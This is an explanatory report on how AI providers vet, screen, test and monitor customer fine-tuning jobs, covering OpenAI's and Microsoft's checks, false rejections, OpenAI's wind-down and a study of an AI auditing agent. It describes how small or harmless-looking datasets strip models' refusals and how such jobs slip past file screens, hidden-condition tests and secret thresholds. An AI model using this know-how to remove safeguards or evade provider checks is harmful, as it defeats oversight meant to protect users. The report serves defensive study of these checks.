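# Screening and Monitoring Customer Fine-Tuning of Powerful AI Models

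## What customer fine-tuning is and where it can be checked

Customer fine-tuning means further training a finished AI model on data that a customer supplies. Businesses use it to give a general-purpose model a house style, make it sort documents into fixed categories, or improve its work in a specialist field such as medicine. The same training can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes because the customer intends it and sometimes without anyone noticing. Companies that sell fine-tuning have therefore added checks. It is unclear how much these checks achieve, because anyone can download a capable open-weight model and train it without going through such a company.

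### Weights, examples and graders

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how probable each next piece of text is, given the text so far. A developer first sets the weights by training the model on a vast body of writing, then adjusts them so that the model follows instructions and declines certain requests, such as those for malware. These trained refusals, along with the filters and account rules around the model, are its safeguards. Fine-tuning changes the finished weights again, using a much smaller set of examples or rewards.

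Supervised fine-tuning works from example answers. The customer collects requests together with the replies that the model ought to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as a formula: starting from weights $\theta$, find the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

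Here $u_i$ is the request in example $i$, $s_i$ the standing instructions that go with it, $a_i$ the customer's reply, and $p$ the model's probability of producing that reply. Training makes the customer's replies as probable as it can. The formula has no term to preserve anything else the model could do before, including refusals. The method also doesn't need much data. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

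Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a grader, a program (often a second model) that scores the model's output. The service has the model generate several answers to each question, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers questions about a firm's security policy. Half of the score depends on the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half on a second model's rating of the explanation. The method works only if the model already succeeds at the task occasionally, because otherwise there are no successful answers to reinforce. Checking a reinforcement job requires reading the scoring rule as well as the questions, because many of the answers are generated only during training, whereas a supervised dataset already contains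 the answers that the model will learn.

A fine-tuning service is a paid interface through which a customer has all this done on the provider's computers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads cleaned data and pays the provider once for the training and again whenever they use the result. The customer can send requests to the new model, but the provider keeps the weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers a way to fine-tune their models or had announced one.

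### One job, five places to look

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of a real fine-tuning job. The team, at the National Research Council Canada, was studying how fine-tuning on ordinary data affects a model's safety. It fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and answers, using 14,624 pairs from each. An Alpaca job cost $17.42 and a Dolly job $37.95.

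Before any of this, a customer needs an account. At this stage the provider can do customer vetting, which means asking who the customer is and what the model is for. Vetting examines the customer's intentions more directly than any other control, and it can stop a job before the provider receives any training data.

The next check is data screening, in which the provider looks for harmful content in the training file's examples before or during training. This requires the provider to inspect what may be confidential business records, and Qi and colleagues list the loss of privacy and the exposure of intellectual property among its drawbacks.

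The third place to check is the training run itself, which in the Canadian log lasted from 14:03 to 14:45. The run takes place on the provider's machines, so the provider chooses the algorithm and most of the settings. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), a typical example of honest use, researchers who wanted a more conversational assistant could not set OpenAI's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) directly. They could set only a multiplier, which they could not find explained in the documentation. A provider can use its control over the run to mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues tried this with 100 harmful examples and 100 safe ones, the share of dangerous test requests that got the worst possible answer fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% for the model before fine-tuning.

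The log records a new model at 14:45 and, in the same second, the start of a test against OpenAI's usage policies. The test took 13 minutes, and OpenAI switched the model on for the customer only after it finished. This kind of post-tuning evaluation tests the model that training produced, regardless of what the data looked like. However, testers can only try questions they think of. Qi and colleagues built one model that gave the worst answers to 4.2% of requests in a normal test and to 63.3% under conditions that a tester would have no reason to try.

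The provider's last opportunity to check fine-tuning is use-time monitoring, in which it checks requests to the fine-tuned model and the model's answers. Fraser and colleagues, safety researchers working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, triggered this control by accident. Partway through their experiment, OpenAI warned them by e-mail that it had flagged their account for "Political Campaigning". The monitoring had worked as designed, and the cause was almost certainly ten questions about promoting political beliefs in the standard safety test they were running. They could not settle the matter before their deadline, so they dropped the ten questions and carried on.

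### Customers who want the safeguards gone, and customers who do not

These controls need to address both customers who fine-tune a model to strip its safeguards and honest customers whose data weaken those safeguards as a side effect. Qi and colleagues give the example of a firm that builds a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model to behave well, and takes no precautions of its own. If fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, the firm may not find out until a student gets a harmful answer.

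Customer vetting does little to prevent an accident by that firm, because the firm has nothing to hide. Data screening does little either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that detectors of toxic text can filter out openly harmful examples but usually miss harmless-looking ones that damage safety. Later controls are more useful against accidents, especially a test of the finished model. An honest customer who learns that the model has got worse will also want to help repair it, unlike a hostile one.

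### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford, brought both problems to wide attention. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its paid service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of requests that received a 5-rated answer before and after fine-tuning.

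| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them, written to weaken refusals | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary data) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary data) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

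(The starting rates differ because the team used different standing instructions with each dataset.)

The paper is best known for the result in the first row, where fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, undid most of the refusals of a model on which OpenAI had done a great deal of safety work. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had not just memorised ten bad answers. In a brief for Stanford HAI, the same researchers suggest that the training removes a guardrail from behaviour the model already had, rather than adding new behaviour, which would explain why so little data is enough.

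The Alpaca and Dolly rows show smaller effects, but these are arguably more awkward for a provider because no one involved has done anything wrong. The paper suggests two possible causes but does not establish which is responsible. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

### Whether newer models behave alike

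OpenAI has since retired the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned copies. The version the team tested was shut down earlier, on 13 September 2024, according to a user's table in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The figures above therefore describe a model no longer in use, and one half of the finding is more dated than the other.

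The Canadian team, Fraser and colleagues, came closest to repeating the earlier work on accidental loss because they used the same ordinary datasets. Their two small open-weight models, from Meta and Mistral, complied with substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning in every case. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, complied with fewer on average than the original model. The team suspects that OpenAI had added protections during training or use, but outsiders cannot see which. On the few hateful requests that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini answered, it sometimes produced threats and insults that the original had not.

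There is less evidence on the deliberate removal of safeguards from newer models on paid services. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, which at least shows that the problem was not limited to GPT-3.5.

The evidence is now mixed on whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes open-weight models less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Only the smallest model got worse on average. The two largest ended about where they began, and one Qwen model improved, with its rate of harmful answers falling from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from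 the same mathematics data in a Llama model of the same generation and size, though less than from openly harmful data.

Studies of medical models disagree even more plainly. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that UltraMedical gave unsafe answers 59.6 percentage points more often than the model it was fine-tuned from, while Aloe-Beta, whose training data included safety examples, improved by 35.8 points. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), by contrast, UltraMedical improved and Aloe got worse. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, compared two Qwen3 models with their medical versions. Both medical versions scored lower on safety, and the larger model's score fell more.

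Part of this is a measurement problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one model trained on mathematics scored as safer than the original on one standard set of questions and less safe on another. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. Researchers still treat the loss as real. As recently as November 2026, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposed a method for repairing it. The evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can damage safeguards but often does not, and that nobody can yet tell which will happen from the training data alone. A provider that wants to know has to test each finished model, preferably with more than one test.

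### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of harmful fine-tuning jobs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. Suppose customers submit 10 harmful jobs and 1,000 harmless ones, and a check flags 9 of the harmful jobs and 20 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%, but 20 of the 29 jobs it flags are harmless. Harmful jobs are presumably rare, so even when the false positive rate is low, most of the customers a check flags may have done nothing wrong.

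Reducing false alarms tends to let more harmful data through, and the 2023 experiments may show a provider going too far in that direction. When OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 fine-tuning, it said that it screened training data with its moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4. Qi and colleagues uploaded 100 openly harmful examples, and the service flagged none, although their own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the worst score. They guessed that OpenAI had set its filter to flag data much less readily than their judge did. If so, the technology to catch those examples already existed, and OpenAI had chosen to keep false alarms down.

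Neither rate captures the accidental cases well. If "harmful" describes the data, a job made of ordinary questions and answers counts as harmless. Passing it does not count as a data-check error, even when the fine-tuned model refuses far less often than the original.

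## Automated checks at OpenAI and Microsoft, and the closing of OpenAI's service

Customers have been able to fine-tune OpenAI's models at OpenAI and at Microsoft, which runs copies of them in its own cloud (formerly sold as Azure OpenAI, now as part of Microsoft Foundry). Both companies automatically check the training data and the finished model, and have filters for models in use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists these as the current defences, with OpenAI and Microsoft as its examples. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the checks work. The companies name many of the harms they look for, but they don't publish their threshold for rejecting a job.

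### Microsoft's two gates

Microsoft took extra precautions when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning, partly to prevent bad actors from adapting a powerful model for malicious ends. It built two automated checks, one before training and one after. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* sets out the rules for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

A fine-tuning job begins when the customer uploads a file of examples. Microsoft's software checks the file for four categories of harmful content: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and "hate and fairness". If it finds content above a set level of severity, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft names the categories in a message to the customer, asks them to fix the data and try again, and doesn't charge for the failed job.

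After training, Microsoft tests the new model before the customer can deploy it. The test simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often the replies contain harmful content in the same four categories. Microsoft uses the same approach on the original models. If the rate is higher than Microsoft accepts, the customer can't deploy the model and again gets a message that names the categories and suggests reviewing the training data. Microsoft waives the charge for the training run here too, although it has already used the computing time. An honest customer whose model is rejected by mistake therefore loses some time but pays no training fee.

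Microsoft sets the thresholds at both gates, and customers cannot change them. Customers can configure their own content filters for models in use, but those settings do not affect the gates.

A customer also cannot avoid the test of the finished model by stopping a job early. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, pausing a job produces a checkpoint (a saved, working copy of the partly trained model), but only after safety evaluations. Customers may also train an already fine-tuned model again on new data. The data check then covers only the newest file, while the test of the finished model covers the combined effect of every round, which is a good reason to have both.

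Microsoft runs these checks in a private workspace dedicated to the customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's other Azure resources. It stores no training data for the checks and records only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This should ease much of a hospital's or bank's worry about letting a provider inspect confidential records. But with only the verdicts, Microsoft can count how many models failed and can't tell whether the verdicts were correct. To check, it would need the customer's uploaded file, which the customer is free to delete.

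The four categories are also narrower than the range of harms people fear from a fine-tuned model. None of them clearly covers malware or fraud, and a chemical recipe written in dry technical language doesn't read like violence. A model that had become much more likely to write malware, but no more likely to produce hateful or gory text, could presumably pass.

After deployment, Microsoft applies default filters to all the OpenAI models it hosts except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The filters cover the same four categories, plus protected material, such as copyrighted text, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it is given. Microsoft also runs its own abuse-detection models alongside OpenAI's models.

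### OpenAI's file screen, safety tests and monitoring

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's screening of training files comes from an error message that rejected customers have copied into the company's developer forum. The message lists two possible grounds for rejection: the file contains "too many examples" that break OpenAI's usage policies, or it is an attempt to produce a model whose answers would break them. The first ground implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, but the message doesn't include the number. It also doesn't specify which ground applied or the category of harm, though Microsoft's equivalent message does name the category.

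OpenAI has published more about its tests of the finished model, which it assesses in 13 categories. Nine have definitions that a customer could apply without help: hate, hate with threats, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, expressions of intent to self-harm, encouragement or instructions for self-harm, and "illicit", meaning advice on how to commit illicit acts. The other four are "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive". OpenAI defines each of these as material of that kind that violates its policies, so a customer whose model fails on "advice" learns only that it gave advice OpenAI doesn't allow.

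The "illicit" category probably matters most for serious harm, and it is very broad. OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift", but the definition would also cover instructions for making a bomb or breaking into a computer network. OpenAI doesn't publish the test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that passed in this category refused to help with weapons or mainly refused to help with petty theft.

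Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test answers in any one category fail. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of questions. A customer whose model is blocked can look up which categories it failed. OpenAI suggests adding training examples in those areas and refers customers to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

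A firm that has accidentally weakened a model's refusals can use the category names to help restore them. Hostile customers see the same feedback, which is a reason not to give more detail. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, since its tests may not suit every use. However, OpenAI says its own evaluation tool is now read-only, and it directs customers to Promptfoo instead.

Both companies test fine-tuned models for harmful answers. This is a reasonable way to detect whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether training has given the model a dangerous new skill. A model could become much better at chemistry and still pass by refusing the test questions. Neither company's guide describes a test for skills gained in training.

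OpenAI's published information on use-time monitoring covers its paid interface as a whole and does not single out fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that since 4 June 2026, developers can ask for moderation scores on both the request and the model's answer, returned with the answer. On 23 June, OpenAI added a dashboard of the requests it has blocked, which shows whose requests they were by using codes that developers attach to each of their own users. A business that runs a chatbot on a fine-tuned model could use these tools to spot trouble among its users.

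OpenAI itself also monitors for misuse, and it flagged the Canadian researchers' account over their safety questions. It has not said whether it monitors fine-tuned models more closely than ordinary ones.

The table compares the two companies' checks before deployment.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for rejecting a training file | Content above a set severity in four categories | Too many examples that break policy, or an attempt to produce answers that would |
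| Test of the finished model | Simulated conversation, four categories | 13 categories |
| Thresholds | Fixed, not published | Fixed, not published |
| What the customer learns from a rejected file | Categories | That the file is unsafe |
| What the customer learns from a failed model | Categories | Categories |
| Charge after a rejection | None | Not stated in its guide |
| What the provider records | The verdict | Not stated in its guide |

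Neither company's documentation gives error rates for its checks, though the companies could publish them without revealing the thresholds. Keeping the thresholds themselves secret may be justified, because a hostile customer who knew them could aim just below them. Researchers have measured detection rates for an AI auditor, which is a different kind of checker, but there are no comparable public figures for these checks.

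### Honest customers whose jobs fail

In August 2025 a developer described a typical problem in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The developer ran every example in a training file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content, and found almost nothing to remove. OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. The developer asked whether the fine-tuning screen was stricter than the public tool, and whether there was a hidden limit on a file's total risk. The only reply came from another customer with the same problem, who thought the check had recently become stricter.

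In October 2025 another developer reported a similar problem in *Fine-tuning blocked*. The public tool flagged nothing in the developer's file, even when set to flag anything with a score above 0.001, an extremely sensitive threshold. OpenAI still refused to train GPT-4.1, its smaller versions or any GPT-4o model on the file, though it accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. The developer complained that OpenAI had not clearly explained what triggers these blocks, despite many similar threads. A second customer added that it was pointless to spend time and money on a dataset that OpenAI might block a month later.

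The error message suggests that the files may have failed a different check from the one the public tool runs. The public tool scores text for harmful content, but OpenAI also rejects files that would teach a model to give forbidden answers, and a file can do that without containing any offensive text. If OpenAI still runs a second screen alongside the moderation tool, as it did in 2023, a file could pass the public tool and still be rejected. The developers may also have been wrong to call their data "clean", and others can't check because the developers didn't post their files.

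The difference between base models is more informative. If the October report is accurate, OpenAI applied a stricter standard to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5. That would fit a 2023 finding that the GPT-3.5 service accepted 100 openly harmful examples. A stricter screen makes sense for newer, more capable models, though it would be expected to raise more false alarms.

Microsoft's customers have run into the same trade-off. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), described a job that failed in February 2025 because of violent content. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and the error message suggested removing examples that were essential to it. Microsoft had already given the organisation permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, so Ayala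 asked whether the same permission could apply to training, but no answer appears below the question.

This looks like a false alarm caused by the design of the check. A classifier's training file would normally have the violent passage in the request and only a label, such as "violent", in the reply. Because supervised fine-tuning teaches only the replies, the model would learn to recognise violence, not to write it. A check that reacts to violent text anywhere in the file can't make that distinction. The error message Ayala quoted referred to the validation file, a separate set of examples that the service uses to measure progress and never trains on, so those examples could not have changed the model's weights.

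OpenAI's test of the finished model has also rejected models by mistake. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer who had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans reported that the model had failed the safety test. The developer then repeated an older job whose model had passed, using the same dataset, settings and random seed (a number that makes the random choices in training repeatable), and the new model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that the developer might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job. This is the strongest evidence of false rejections in the forum threads, because OpenAI apparently found something to fix.

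Some jobs failed during the safety test for purely technical reasons. By March 2026, customers were discussing a GPT-4.1 mini job that had stopped with an internal error after three attempts to run a refusal test. Such an error does not show whether the model was safe, but it still leaves the customer without a model.

Chance could also make a model pass one day and fail the next. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. Fraser and colleagues studied whether safety scores are repeatable, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, and concluded that fine-tuning disrupts the consistency of safety tests. Suppose that a provider asks 100 questions in one category and blocks the model if more than five answers are harmful. (These numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.) For a model that gives a harmful answer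 4% of the time, the probability of a block is

$$P(X>5)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}(0.04)^k(0.96)^{100-k}\approx 0.21$$

where $X$ is the number of harmful answers and each answer is independent of the others. This model is on the right side of the 5% line, but the test would block it about one time in five. A model with a harmful-answer rate of 8% is on the wrong side, and it would pass about 18% of the time. Asking more questions would reduce both errors. A provider that tests 13 categories also gives a borderline model 13 chances to fail.

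These complaints show that false rejections happen, but not how often. Nobody outside the companies knows how many jobs passed, and customers whose jobs pass have little reason to post about it. Some customers whose jobs were rejected may have given up without complaining. The threads also can't reveal harmful jobs that passed the checks, because the customers who submitted them would hardly report it.

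### OpenAI winds down fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. OpenAI lists three dates for the platform itself, and the shutdown of the underlying models adds two more:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start jobs |
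| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining active customers lose the ability to start jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

In May, OpenAI promised that customers could keep using their fine-tuned models until it retired the base models. It had not yet announced a shutdown date for GPT-4.1. One participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum discussion, expected six months' notice, the minimum in OpenAI's policy for generally available models. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown. Its policy allows shorter notice where safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI has not said that either was the reason. A customer who trains a model on the last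 permitted day will be able to use it for eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

OpenAI gave a commercial and technical reason for closing the platform. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes its e-mail to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", OpenAI wrote, and it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. A business can now often get the house style it wants by describing it in the prompt, the text a model receives with each request.

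Others in the industry found this plausible. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives, for both sellers and buyers. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for observing AI systems, said a few specialist companies are training models more than ever, with their own teams and hardware, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

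OpenAI's customers were more suspicious, but they suspected financial motives. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer wondered whether the company wanted to cut costs and complained that the change removed much of the appeal of its services. A participant in the longer discussion guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power and might bring fine-tuning back when it had more. None of these people mentioned safety, and neither did OpenAI in the reason it gave, so nothing here suggests that the closure was a safety measure.

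Whatever its motive, the closure nevertheless affects safety. Since 7 May, nobody has been able to open a new OpenAI account and use it to fine-tune a model, which is a tighter restriction than any data screen or model test. It is also crude, because it excludes honest and hostile newcomers alike, and it lets existing customers continue on the basis of past fine-tuning without finding out anything more about who they are.

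The closing of OpenAI's service doesn't end the fine-tuning of its models, because Microsoft has kept its own service open. In February 2026, before OpenAI's announcement, davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee, invited customers from elsewhere to bring their training data to Microsoft in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. The post said that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of these two models, and that from April Microsoft would be the only company offering to train them. New customers had until 31 March to sign up. Existing customers could continue training until at least the end of September 2026 and use their fine-tuned models until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family, Microsoft planned to continue training until it retired the base models and to keep the fine-tuned versions running for another year. Once OpenAI stops accepting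 jobs, customers who want to fine-tune one of these models will have to pass Microsoft's checks, with their four categories.

### Which models customers could tune in 2026

OpenAI's list of models that customers could fine-tune had already become short when the wind-down began. Microsoft's was longer because it included some open-weight models from other developers. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon, but did not name the versions.

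| Provider | Models open to fine-tuning in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano (supervised); o4-mini (reinforcement) |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano (supervised); o4-mini (reinforcement); GPT-5 (reinforcement, private preview) |
| Microsoft, open-weight models | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b (supervised, public preview) |
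| Google | Gemini, versions not named |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude, versions not named |

The four models on OpenAI's list date from April 2025, and none was a frontier model (one of the most capable available). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 that July, and by the autumn it was recommending a GPT-6 model to replace GPT-4.1. Customers could use the newer models but could not fine-tune them through the self-serve platform.

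The closest case was GPT-5 at Microsoft, which offered a form of reinforcement fine-tuning that trains the model to use a customer's own software tools while it works through a problem. This was a private preview, so Microsoft chose who could take part, and the version on offer dated from August 2025. GPT-5.5 had overtaken that version by May 2026, and OpenAI will shut down its own copy of it on 11 December 2026. Sawers's report leaves the question open for Gemini and Claude.

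If a harmful job passed the checks at OpenAI or Microsoft in 2026, the customer got an altered version of a model that was usually at least a year old, which reduced the harm a mistake could do. For the same reason, the record of these checks is a poor guide to how they would perform on a frontier model, where the same mistake could do more damage.

OpenAI has meanwhile trained and offered its own specialist versions of a newer model. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is trained for security work such as testing whether a network can withstand an attack. Customers must apply, and OpenAI approves them separately for this model. Because OpenAI controls the training, it doesn't need to screen anyone's training data, but it does have to decide which customers to trust with the model. OpenAI has not presented this as a replacement for fine-tuning, and it wouldn't help a company that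 wants a model trained on its own documents.

Microsoft, by contrast, is giving customers more control over training. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, announced a public preview of Programmed Training in November. The customer writes the training loop (the program that runs each step of the training), and Microsoft supplies the processors. A check that inspects a finished file of examples before training begins is a poor fit for this service, because the customer's program might select or generate examples as it runs. That leaves more for the test of the finished model to catch.

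## An AI auditor that inspects the data and the finished model

OpenAI and Microsoft publish no error rates for their checks. The most detailed public figures for a check of this kind come from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), which tested an AI model as the auditor. The auditor received a customer's training data, could question the customer's model before and after fine-tuning, and rated the danger of the job. With all its tools, it flagged 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. A file screen would have caught very little in the same data. But the 1% is less certain than it looks, and even if it were accurate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

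### How the audit works

Some harmful datasets contain no example that looks harmful on its own, so a screen that scores examples one at a time can't catch them, however strict its threshold. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their eight harmful datasets, and it flagged nothing in most of them. A standard safety test of the finished model can fail too. Several of the harmful models looked fairly safe until the researchers adapted their questions to the training data. An auditor that sees both the data and the model can adapt its questions in this way.

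The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, working from written instructions with no extra training. Anthropic's more capable Opus 4 was unsuitable because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material. Sonnet 4 had up to six tools. It could read the training file one example at a time, or ask for a summary of the whole file, which a cheaper model prepared in batches of 100 examples. It could ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question and compare their answers. It could run the benchmark of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, or a version reworded to suit the training data. It could also write and run short programs.

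The auditor could use these tools in any order until it had enough evidence, then wrote a report and gave a risk score from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, 0 to 2 meant that the model behaved safely throughout, 5 to 6 that it gave some worrying answers in specific contexts, and 9 to 10 that it had failed severely and systematically. To turn the score into a decision, a provider picks a threshold and flags every job whose score reaches it.

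### Thirteen jobs, 20 audits of each

Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 models that they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid service. Eight were harmful models recreated from published research, and OpenAI's checks had stopped none of them. The other five were harmless, each trained on a different dataset: Alpaca (the everyday questions and answers that the Canadian team used), a similar collection called HelpSteer, protein sequences paired with diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and deliberately insecure code written for teaching. These five are difficult cases because harmless training can also weaken a model's refusals.

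For each choice of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The whole experiment included more than 1,400 audits. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates. The last column is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

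| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, reworded benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
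| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, reworded benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and programming | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Ten pooled audits, data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

Reading the data was the most useful single tool, but alone it caught only 23.1% of harmful jobs at the 1% level, compared with 19.4% for the benchmark alone. Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless because the auditor had nothing to guide its questions. With every tool available, the auditor caught each of the eight harmful jobs at least once in 20 attempts, and for many of them it also correctly explained the purpose of the training.

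### Why more tools did not always help

Extra tools raised the scores of harmful jobs, but also those of some harmless jobs. On the reworded benchmark, detection at the 1% level fell from 47.7% to 4.2% when Egler and colleagues gave the auditor the whole-file summary, then rose to 56.2% when they also added programming.

The 13-fold difference between the last two settings at a 1% false positive rate is probably due to chance rather than the programming tool. The two settings perform almost equally at a 5% false positive rate, and their AUROCs are identical. A few harmless audits probably happened to get very high scores in one setting but not the other, which can greatly change the results when the threshold allows only one false alarm in 100.

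The auditor sometimes had good reason to be suspicious of a harmless job. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests in Kashmiri instead of refusing, though the answers were mostly gibberish. In one audit, the protein model answered some dangerous biology questions that the original had refused, and the auditor gave it a 6. Such a warning is a false alarm if the provider only wants to catch hostile customers, but it is useful if the provider wants to keep weakened models out of use. In the experiment, every high score for these five jobs counted as an error.

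A skilled auditor can also get harmful answers out of a model that is no more harmful than most. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their approach, and in one transcript the auditor got such answers from the Alpaca model. A better auditor than Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models, would probably catch more of the harmful jobs, but it would also be better at making harmless models misbehave. The three auditors in the experiment show a similar trade-off. Qwen 2.5 72B gave harmless jobs suitably low scores but seldom exposed the harmful ones. Sonnet 4 was the best at exposing harmful jobs but also the most prone to false alarms, and OpenAI's o3 fell in between.

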